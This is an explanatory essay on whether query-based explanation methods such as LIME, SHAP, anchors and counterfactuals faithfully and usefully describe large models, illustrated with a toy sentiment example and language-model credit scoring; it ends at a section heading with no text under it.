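# Do model-agnostic explanations show what large models really do, and are they precise enough to act on?

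## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A machine learning model turns an input, such as a loan application or a page of text, into an output, such as a probability or an answer. A large model computes its output using billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell why it gave that output just by reading them. Model-agnostic explanation methods change the input and record how the output changes, without examining the weights. They then summarize the results, often in a chart with a score for each word or each field of a form. The two best known are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs, and SHAP, which divides the output among the parts of the input. Critics say that the explanations may not match what the model does and that they are too coarse to act on.

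Credit scoring illustrates both complaints. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review, lists SHAP and LIME as the most common ways to explain a trained language model in that field. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three open language models the details of past loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform, and asked for the probability that each borrower would repay in full. Each application had 21 features, such as income, loan amount and purpose, and an explanation gives each feature a score. The researchers then ran SHAP on 250 loans, which took about 440 model calls per loan. For Gemma-2-9B, the most accurate of the three models, the borrower's credit grade has the highest score of the ten features they tabulate, at 0.079. Revolving utilisation, the share of available credit already in use, scores 0.044, annual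 income 0.031, and the term of the loan 0.002.

If a lender turned someone down because of Gemma's estimate and offered a chart of this kind as the reason, it would matter whether the chart was true of the model. AlMarri and colleagues ran into this question when they asked Gemma how a borrower's debt-to-income ratio bears on repayment. Its answer was that the effect is negative, yet SHAP gave high ratios a positive contribution to Gemma's own estimates. They treated SHAP as the standard and counted the mismatch against Gemma's answer. That assumes SHAP correctly describes the model, which its critics dispute.

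The other question is whether the chart tells anyone what to do. An applicant cannot raise their credit grade at will. An analyst at the lender learns that revolving utilisation weighs more than income, but not whether that is a fault or how to fix it.

### Why anyone explains a model from queries alone

Teams use model-agnostic explanations partly for convenience. A team that explains its models by querying them can replace a decision tree with a neural network and keep the same charts, or compare two models using the same method. It can also choose the terms in which the explanation is given. For example, a chart can show a score for each word even if the text classifier computes with long lists of numbers that stand for words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made this case in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), published the same year they introduced LIME.

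Outsiders more often use model-agnostic methods because they have to. White-box methods, which use a model's weights, gradients or internal activations, need access that the owners of many leading models do not give. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods cannot be used on the powerful proprietary models that cause most of the safety concern. An auditor or a customer can still send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats this as the minimum access for an informative audit, and adds that the results are bound to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

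That assurance covers only the raw record of which output the model gave to which input. An explanation can mislead even when every such record is accurate, because it compresses hundreds of them into a few numbers, and many of the inputs may be ones no applicant would ever submit.

### Plausible, faithful to behaviour, faithful to process

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference with two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody, while a list of the features people say they would use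 themselves would easily convince them but have nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

Neither people's approval of an explanation nor their success in using it therefore shows that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though the system picked every highlighted item at random.

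We also need to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness is how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs on changed inputs, and process faithfulness is how well it matches the computation inside the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction and calls a match with the internal steps "explanatory faithfulness". According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), methods that explain a trained model from outside typically aim only at behaviour.

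The distinction matters only if models with the same outputs can reason differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the testing in the field assumes they can't. Lyu and colleagues reject that assumption, pointing out that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by different steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1. An account in which only A matters predicts every output correctly, and so does an account in which only B matters, so querying the network can't distinguish them. Changing the nodes directly can. If X is held at 0 and A is set to 1, the output becomes 1, which refutes the account in which only B matters. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the account in which only A matters.

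Trained networks can differ in this way too. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks of similar structure, trained on the same clock arithmetic (8 + 6 = 2, modulo 12), learn qualitatively different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these are the same algorithm at a more abstract level. So whether two models share a process depends partly on how abstractly the process is described.

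Anyone with query access can therefore test behavioural faithfulness directly by changing the input in a new way, using the explanation to predict the output, and comparing the prediction with the model's actual output. Testing process faithfulness also requires access to the internals. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), which concerns language models' explanations of their own answers, argues that tests confined to outputs measure only self-consistency. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing the input changes the output, we have learned that the reasoning depends on that input. This seems right, since any account of Gemma's workings is false if it leaves out a feature on which its estimates demonstrably depend. But the dependence alone does not show how the feature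 enters the computation.

White-box access does not solve every problem either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that, even with full access to a tiny network's internals, researchers found incompatible explanations of it that all met the same standards of validity.

Queries can also expose errors that at first seem to be about process. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Race correlates with both, so a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one, could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The surrogate's fidelity,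 its measured agreement with the model on a sample of inputs, would be high on the existing records. But if race is changed on a record while age and criminal history stay fixed, the surrogate's prediction changes and the model's does not. A few such queries would reveal this failure of behavioural faithfulness.

### Too coarse in what respect?

The complaint about coarseness runs together several things that can vary separately. The examples below use invented figures for a refused loan.

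| Part of granularity | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit scored | A score for "credit history" as a whole, or one for each missed payment |
| Content of the statement | "Income: −0.03", or "approval if income rises from $38,000 to $44,000" |
| Range of inputs covered | This application only, or every applicant with an income under $50,000 |
| Part of the system it points to | The income line of the prompt, or a group of neurons in one layer |

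The unit is the easiest to adjust. For instance, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) presents a method that starts with large pieces of a text and moves to smaller ones.

The content of the statement is harder, because a score can hide how features work together. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a neural network that had judged the sentence "This is not bad" to be positive. Both "not" and "bad" received positive scores, though only their combination made the sentence positive. This is an interaction, a joint effect of several features that differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a bar chart of single words cannot show it. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input close to the original that gets a different output. It has the opposite limitation, because it gives insight into which features matter but not into how much (*Agentic Large Language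 Models*, 2026).

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned against assuming that an explanation of one behaviour applies to the model in general, since a single large model serves many tasks and may handle them differently. Model-agnostic methods can also point only to the input, which suits an applicant or someone who writes prompts but is less useful to an engineer who wants to know which component to repair.

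Finer explanations are not always better, though. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that white-box methods that intervene on internal components produce findings so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of the model's overall behaviour. Readers also differ in how much detail they can handle. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a patient user worked through 29,050. It is hard to judge whether an explanation is too coarse without knowing which decision it is meant to inform.

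### What counts as actionable

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions toward goals outside interpretability, and they grade it on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, while an exact specification scores high. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action helps.

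In the loan case, advice to examine how the model handles revolving credit would rank low on both concreteness and validation. An instruction to delete that field from the prompt is concrete but untested. If the lender deletes the field, reruns the model on loans with known outcomes and gets more accurate estimates, the deletion is also validated.

"Actionable" also has an older and narrower sense, in which an explanation is actionable if it helps the person concerned to get a different result next time, for example by raising their income. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) observes that a counterfactual explanation may describe the model's behaviour perfectly and still be useless to an applicant because it requires a different age. It also describes a heat map on a mammogram that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found, but doesn't help with the diagnosis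 or with what to do next. Conversely, a very coarse finding can be enough to act on. A lender who learns that a credit model responds to race at all has grounds to withdraw it, without knowing the size of the effect.

### How the doubt developed

Both parts of this criticism are about as old as the methods. When Ribeiro and colleagues argued for model-agnostic explanation in 2016, they listed actionability among its open challenges and conceded that some legal or ethical settings may demand exact explanations. In a 2018 survey, *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu noted that an explanation based only on inputs and outputs is not guaranteed to reflect the model's decision process. The explanation might make sense to people, they wrote, while the model worked in an entirely different way.

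Rudin went beyond this caution and made two separate criticisms, that explanations are unfaithful to what the model computes and that even correct ones often leave out too much. She wrote that explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation with perfect fidelity would be the model itself. If one explanation in ten is wrong, a user who cannot tell which one has no reason to trust any of them. She proposed using models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

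The first argument rules out only a simple substitute that agrees with a complicated model everywhere. A narrow statement about the model can still be exactly true. For example, one query can confirm that raising this applicant's income by a given amount flips this decision. The point about the unidentified tenth is more serious, and Jacovi and Goldberg in effect answer it. They expected that strict faithfulness would never be found, and asked researchers to measure instead how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which regions of the input. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly does not guarantee that its explanations show the actual decision process, but holds that they need only be faithful enough for their purpose.

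Meanwhile the doubt spread beyond model-agnostic methods. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) claims in a section heading that tools for explaining such models are absent or lack faithfulness. The tools it discusses are white-box analysis and reasoning that the models write out themselves. In 2026, Gao and colleagues still describe a "fidelity gap" between explanation and computation, and they extend it to white-box tools that reconstruct a model's activations only approximately. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that faithfulness is usually necessary, but that an explanation may be correct "yet too coarse to provide meaningful insight". Although Rudin is one of them, they accept that after-the-fact methods are often the only ones available for large language models, which have no known equivalent that is interpretable by design.

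### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can show whether a method has a stated property for every model that meets the assumptions, but not whether the property is useful in practice. Lyu and colleagues caution that a method may be unfaithful even if it has every property that researchers treat as necessary for faithfulness.

Researchers can test an explanation against a model's actual process when they know what the model relies on, because they built it or trained it to use a particular feature. However, such models may be simpler or stranger than the ones people use. With a commercial language model, researchers can delete the words the explanation scores highest and measure how much the output changes. This gives evidence about the model's behaviour, but the evidence is imperfect because deleting any words may affect the output by leaving gaps in the text.

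Experiments with people show whether explanations improve decisions. The punctuation example shows that this is a separate question from whether the explanations are faithful. Engineering trials give the most direct evidence of whether explanations can be acted on, if they compare the explanation-guided change with an ordinary alternative such as rewriting the prompt. Surveys and regulations show who uses explanations and who demands them, but not whether the explanations are correct.

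## How an explanation is computed from queries alone

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations differ in how they change the input and how they summarise the model's outputs. The earlier example, "This is not bad", is short enough to work through with all four methods.

Suppose a sentiment model scores every text from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as positive. Suppose also that we can remove only the words "not" and "bad".

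| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "not" only | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Alone, "not" lowers the score by 0.1 and "bad" by 0.4. If these effects added up, the complete sentence would score 0. It scores 0.8, so the interaction between the two words is 0.8 (0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5). These four queries cover every text that the example allows, so any misleading result below comes from how a method summarises the outputs.

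### LIME fits a simple formula near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It takes a model, one input and a limit on how many features the explanation may mention, and it returns a short list of features with a weight for each. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the released program works on a text:

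1. It makes changed copies, 5,000 by default. For each copy it picks at random how many distinct words to remove and then which ones, and it removes every occurrence of them.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear surrogate to the outputs. The surrogate consists of a constant and one number per word, and its prediction for a copy is the constant plus the numbers of the words still present.

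The last step looks for the surrogate g with the smallest weighted error:

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original text, z is a changed copy and f(z) is the model's output for that copy. The list z′ records which words the copy keeps. D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, only copies that keep most of the words have much influence. Ribeiro and colleagues also allow at most K words to have a nonzero weight. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so they pick them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, then fit the weights by least squares.

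If the four texts in the example count equally, the constant is 0.3, the weight of "not" is 0.3 and the weight of "bad" is 0. The surrogate predicts 0.6 for both texts that contain "not" and 0.3 for both that don't. Each prediction is off by 0.2, and the surrogate explains 36% of the variance in the model's scores. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating the surrogate's fidelity from the sampled copies and showing it to the user. Without that figure, a bar chart of the word weights would not show how poorly the surrogate fits.

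The weights change if texts closer to the original count for more. The released program gives each copy an importance of exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²), where t is the share of distinct words removed and ν is the width. The next table applies that formula to the example, including each of the four texts once and leaving out the program's small penalty on large weights.

| Width ν | Weight of "not" | Weight of "bad" |
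|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the default) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited (all texts equal) | 0.30 | 0.00 |

At the default width, the text with neither word has almost no influence, so a linear formula can fit the other three texts almost exactly. Each word's weight is then the drop in score when that word is deleted from the complete sentence, from 0.8 to 0.1 for "not" and from 0.8 to 0.4 for "bad". Measured with the same weighting of the texts, fidelity rises from 36% to over 99%, although this surrogate predicts −0.30 for the text with neither word, which the model scores at 0.5. A high fidelity figure therefore means little unless the width is reported with it.

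Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fit straight lines to a curve of one variable around the same point, and the lines slope up or down depending on the range they fit. They compare this to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but the best route for a long one may start in another direction.

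The random copies also make the weights vary. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an analysis of LIME on tables, notes that the weights are themselves random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, but the number that guarantees this rises as steeply as the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and it rises further as the neighbourhood narrows. The guarantee is conservative, and far fewer copies may be enough in practice, but the proof does not show that 5,000 are.

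The user also chooses the features, and some choices make a correct explanation impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains an image's label by hiding patches of the image, and no list of patches can show that the label depends on the colour of the whole picture.

### SHAP divides up the difference from a baseline

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline. The score of feature i is its Shapley value:

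φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is the change in output when we add feature i to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if we add all the features in random order. A Shapley value is thus the average change in output when we add a feature, taken over all possible orders.

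Two words can be added in only two orders. Adding "not" first lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4, and adding "bad" then raises it to 0.8. Adding "bad" first lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, and adding "not" then raises it to 0.8. The average change is 0.3 for "not" (from −0.1 and 0.7) and 0 for "bad" (from −0.4 and 0.4).

The scores add up to 0.3, the difference between the output of 0.8 and the baseline output of 0.5. This property is called completeness, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. For a loan application with 21 features, the 21 scores add up to the difference between this applicant's estimate and the baseline estimate. LIME's weights don't have to add up to the difference, and in the example they add up to 1.10 at the default width.

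Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two further conditions. A missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. This result is a large part of SHAP's appeal. But Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it applies only after someone has chosen one of several possible value functions.

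Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so an explanation method has to replace the absent features with other values. The simplest option is to take those values from a single reference input. Another is to take them from many other records and average the outputs, whether or not the resulting combinations are realistic. A third is to average only over values that usually occur with the features that are present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the third way but suggest assuming that the features are independent to simplify the calculation, which amounts to the second way.

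The second and third options can give different scores when features are correlated. Imagine a credit model that uses only income, in a town where everyone asks for a loan of exactly twice their income. If the stand-in values come from unrelated records, income gets the whole score and the loan amount gets zero. If the stand-in values have to fit the features that are present, the loan amount reveals the income, and each feature gets half the score. A lender who wants to know whether the model uses the loan amount needs the scores based on unrelated records, because they show which features the model uses. The other scores show what one can infer about the model's output from each feature.

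The baseline matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two numbers and explain its output of 1 for the input (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), each number receives half the credit. Against (1, 0), the first number receives nothing and the second receives everything. The "not bad" example behaves in the same way:

| Baseline text | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" | Sum |
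|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "not" only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

All three rows satisfy completeness and come from the same model, but each explains a different comparison. Likewise, a lender will get different scores for a refused applicant depending on whether it compares them with the average applicant or with the average borrower it approved.

The remaining difficulty is cost. An exact calculation needs the value of every subset of features, which is 2,097,152 subsets for a 21-feature loan application. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a weighted regression much like LIME's. It fits a linear surrogate to the values of the subsets, and it weights a subset S by

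(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the complete set, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. In the example this fixes the constant at 0.5 and the sum of the two scores at 0.3. The best remaining fit is again 0.3 and 0. The surrogate then predicts 0.8 for "not" alone and 0.5 for "bad" alone, each 0.4 too high.

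LIME's weights fall steadily as more of the input is removed, whereas Shapley weights are largest for sets with very few or nearly all of the features. With 21 features, a set of one has about 92,000 times the weight of a set of ten. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weightings lead to other recognisable coefficients, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that switching from LIME's weighting to Shapley's significantly changes which features get credit for non-linear effects. The equal weighting in the "not bad" example matches the Shapley values only because there are two features. If a model outputs 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a weight of 1/4 in an equally weighted fit.

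In practice, Kernel SHAP queries the model on only a sample of the subsets. AlMarri and colleagues' 440 model calls per loan could cover at most about one subset in 5,000. *shapr* (2025), which documents a software package for Shapley values, describes drawing subsets in proportion to their weights and always including the empty and complete sets. The regression forces the surrogate to match the model on those two sets, so the scores add up to the correct total however few other subsets the program samples, even if the individual scores are inaccurate.

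### Anchors give a rule that keeps the decision the same

A LIME chart does not show which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, describe this weakness in *Anchors* (2018). A reader who sees a positive weight for "not" in "not bad" might expect the word to help in other sentences too, but it does not help in "not good". *Anchors* instead explains a decision with an if-then rule, called an anchor. If an input satisfies the rule, the model almost always makes the same decision, even when the rest of the input changes.

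An anchor's precision is how often changed copies that satisfy its rule get the same decision as the original. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. An anchor's coverage is the probability that a changed copy satisfies the rule. Among rules that are precise enough, the researchers prefer the one with the highest coverage, because a rule that repeats the whole input would be perfectly precise but useless.

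There are too many possible rules to test them all, so the program builds a rule one condition at a time. It starts with an empty rule, which every copy satisfies, and tries adding each condition in turn. It queries the model on copies that satisfy each candidate rule, using most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the most precise candidate and repeats until it has enough evidence that the rule meets the threshold. Stopping at that point keeps the rule short, which usually gives it wider coverage.

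*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the released program generates copies by default by, in effect, flipping a coin for each word outside the rule and replacing the word on heads. Under the empty rule, a quarter of the copies keep both "not" and "bad", and only those are positive. If the rule requires only "not", half of its copies also keep "bad", so its precision is 0.5. A rule that requires only "bad" has the same precision. Only the rule that requires both words reaches 0.95, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of a quarter. The anchor is therefore "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the text is positive".

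Unlike the scores of 0.3 and 0, this rule shows the interaction. But it leaves out the sizes of the effects, and it would be the same if the complete sentence scored 0.51. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) raise this general objection to measures that consider only the decision, and note that doctors care more about the odds of cancer than about a yes or no. The required precision is also a free choice. With a threshold of 0.5, either word alone would have been an acceptable anchor.

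Ribeiro and colleagues say that the user of an anchor knows exactly when it applies to other inputs. The user can check whether an input meets the anchor's condition, but the anchor's precision depends on how the program generates altered copies of the original input. Suppose the anchor "not" and "bad" has a precision of 1 on altered copies of "This is not bad". "The food was bad and not worth the money" also contains both words, but that precision is poor evidence that a model would find it positive. Lopardo and colleagues add that the released program's default way of replacing words differs from the one in the paper, so the same precision threshold can refer to different tests.

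For tables, the rules can read like a lending policy. In an experiment on LendingClub loans, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model made of 400 decision trees. One anchor predicted "bad loan" for a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less. Another predicted "good loan" for scores between 649 and 699 if the amount was between $5,400 and $10,000. An applicant with a score of 640 can learn from the first rule that asking for a smaller loan would probably not help. The rule does not show what would help, because it covers only cases in which the decision stays the same.

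### Counterfactual explanations give a change that reverses the decision

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for people in that applicant's position. Such an explanation gives new values for some features and the output the model would return if everything else stayed the same. For example, the model would approve the application if the applicant's income were £45,000 instead of £30,000.

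For a model with a numerical output, Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the changed input and the original. The first term penalises inputs that miss the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. They solve the problem repeatedly with larger and larger values of λ, until the output is close enough to the target. Several searches from random starting points can end at different inputs, which gives the user a choice of counterfactuals.

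One query is enough to check the statement, but finding it is harder. Wachter and colleagues used a standard neural network optimiser that follows the model's gradients, which requires white-box access. Someone with query access alone has to try changes to the input, for example by deleting words one at a time and then in pairs.

In the "not bad" example, this takes two queries. Deleting "bad" lowers the score to 0.4 and deleting "not" lowers it to 0.1, so the model no longer classifies the text as positive after either deletion. Counting a score of 0.5 as positive would change neither this result nor the anchor. The two counterfactuals are equally close, and a user shown only one might think the other word doesn't matter. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, in case the person cannot make the change described by a single one.

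The distance is the main free choice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. One white student had a grade average of 3.7, an LSAT score of 48 and an above-average prediction. They searched for the nearest student with an average prediction, using three distances:

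| Distance | Grade average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, divided by each feature's typical deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The first answer is impossible. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a huge change in grades looks small if the distance ignores the units. Wachter and colleagues prefer the third distance because it tends to change only a few features, which makes the explanations easier to understand. With it, the counterfactuals for two black students with below-average predictions raised their LSAT scores and changed their race to white. This is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that doesn't change race does not show that the predictions were independent of race, because it reports only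 one of the changes that would have worked.

### Four answers about the same sentence

The four methods' results for "This is not bad" are all correct, but they give very different impressions of the word "bad".

| Method and settings | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, default width | "not" 0.70, "bad" 0.40 | How much does the score drop if one word goes? |
| SHAP, baseline with neither word | "not" 0.30, "bad" 0 | How much does each word add on average, over all orders? |
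| Anchor, precision of at least 0.95 | Both words present: positive | Which words are enough to keep the decision? |
| Counterfactual, fewest deletions | Delete either word: not positive | What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? |

An editor who cuts "bad" because the SHAP chart gives it a zero will halve the score and lose the positive verdict. The zero is correct as an average of −0.4 and 0.4, but the effect of one cut to one text can differ from the average. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) constructs a similar case with three features, where one has a Shapley value of zero, yet changing any one of the three reverses the decision. The paper also shows that a feature can have a large positive weight even when changing it doesn't change the decision. More generally, Wang and colleagues write that feature attributions cannot easily capture groups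 of features that cancel each other out.

A disagreement between two explanations is therefore weak evidence that either is unfaithful. LIME's 0.40 and SHAP's 0 for "bad" both accurately summarize the same four outputs. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since the equally weighted surrogate and the Shapley values both give the zero that misleads the editor. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution relies on assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the scores. For a credit decision, this would mean stating at least the baseline, how absent features were treated and the number of queries.

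However, reporting them would not turn one kind of answer into another. Wachter and colleagues say of their own method that a counterfactual does not help someone who wants to know the slope of the model near their input, and that a slope may not help someone deciding whether to reapply after a pay rise. With only two words, the user can avoid the problem by reading the four scores directly. This is not possible with 21 features or a page of text, so the user has to decide what they want to know before choosing a method.

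## Applying the methods to large language models

LIME and SHAP can work directly on the number a classifier returns for each label, but a language model that writes text does not supply such a number. Suppose a lender gives a model a loan file of 20 sentences, and the model writes "Decline: the applicant's income has fallen for two years." To explain this answer with either method, the lender must make four choices, each of which affects the explanation: what number will represent the answer, which pieces of the file to score, what to put in place of a missing piece, and how many times to run the model.

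### Turning an answer into a number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post, therefore treats the model as a classifier with a very large set of labels. In its example, a model given "Is this the Krusty Krab?" assigns the token "No" a probability of about 36%, and SHAP can divide that probability among the question's tokens, as it would for any other classifier. Whole answers are harder to explain because each token in the answer needs its own explanation. The question has eight tokens, so a six-token answer would need 48 scores.

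MExGen, the method that *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* presents, reduces the answer to one number. It gives the model a changed input x and calculates how probable the original answer would now be:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. If S falls sharply when a sentence is missing from the file, that sentence gets a high score.

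Outsiders often cannot compute S. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-5 and Claude return no token probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini return only those of the most likely tokens. That list may be too short, because changing the input can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens drop off the list. These details date from the time of GPT-5, and providers can change what they return with each new model, so an auditor has to check that model's documentation.

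If the lender can see only the model's text, it could record 1 if the model still declines and 0 if it doesn't. This is crude, because it would usually miss a fall in the probability of "Decline" from 95% to 55%. The lender could detect the fall by running each changed file 100 times and counting the refusals, with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, but this would take 100 times as many runs.

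MExGen lets the model write a new answer and uses a small second model to measure how similar that answer is to the original. One such measure, BERTScore, matches the words of the two texts by meaning. But the lender may not care about similar wording, because two assessments can be nearly identical except that one says "approve" and the other says "decline".

The choice of number strongly affects the explanation. For news summaries, the rankings based on text similarity had a correlation of at most 0.58 with the ranking based on probabilities, where 1 means the same order. In a question-answering test, the highest correlation was 0.47. The researchers also showed explanations to 88 machine learning practitioners, of whom 57% thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model wrote its summary and 35% preferred the probability version. They infer that having access only to the model's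 text may sometimes lose nothing. But the survey measured how plausible the explanations seemed, and the low correlations suggest that the two versions explain different things.

### Removing part of a text

The lender can score tokens, words, phrases, sentences or whole documents. ContextCite, a relative of LIME for generated text, works at one of these levels, such as sentences. Larger units are usually easier to remove cleanly. A loan file is still readable with one sentence missing, but removing two words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad". Models learn mostly from natural text, so their output for such fragments may show how they handle broken language but little about how they process the original sentence. Replacing the missing words with a blank marker keeps their positions but still produces unusual text.

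In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fill the gaps with fluent text. Their program chooses which words to keep and prompts a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to replace the others. In half of the 20 copies, the replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label, and in the other half they are meant to push the classifier towards a different label. The program then runs the classifier on the copies and fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does.

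The researchers tested this on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers (small language models trained to label text) had labelled correctly. They report ROC-AUC scores 34% to 135% higher than LIME's. ROC-AUC is the chance that a word human annotators marked as important scores higher than a word they did not mark, so random scoring would give 0.5.

| Task | LIME | SHAP | LIME-LLM | Gain over LIME |
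|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.510 | 0.529 | 0.681 | 34% |
| Toxic language | 0.336 | 0.521 | 0.627 | 87% |
| Grammatical errors | 0.255 | 0.544 | 0.598 | 135% |

These are gains in plausibility, meaning agreement with people, although Mihaila and colleagues describe them as gains in fidelity. If a classifier relied on the wrong words, a faithful explanation of it would score badly on this test.

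The percentages are also high in large part because LIME's scores are very low. SHAP deletes words too, yet LIME-LLM beats it by only 10% to 29%, so broken text cannot fully explain LIME's results. On the grammar task, reversing LIME's ranking would give a score of 0.745, which is better than LIME-LLM's. A score so far below chance suggests a systematic cause, perhaps the sign of the weights.

LIME-LLM is more likely to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and it gives Claude a target label. Claude's judgment of what matters therefore helps determine which texts the classifier receives. This could bring the explanation closer to human opinion without making it describe the classifier more accurately.

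Fluent replacements also change the baseline, so each score depends on which words the second model generates. It is also unclear whether fluency improves faithfulness. The MExGen paper found no measurable benefit from filling gaps with a language model instead of a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

### Paying for the queries

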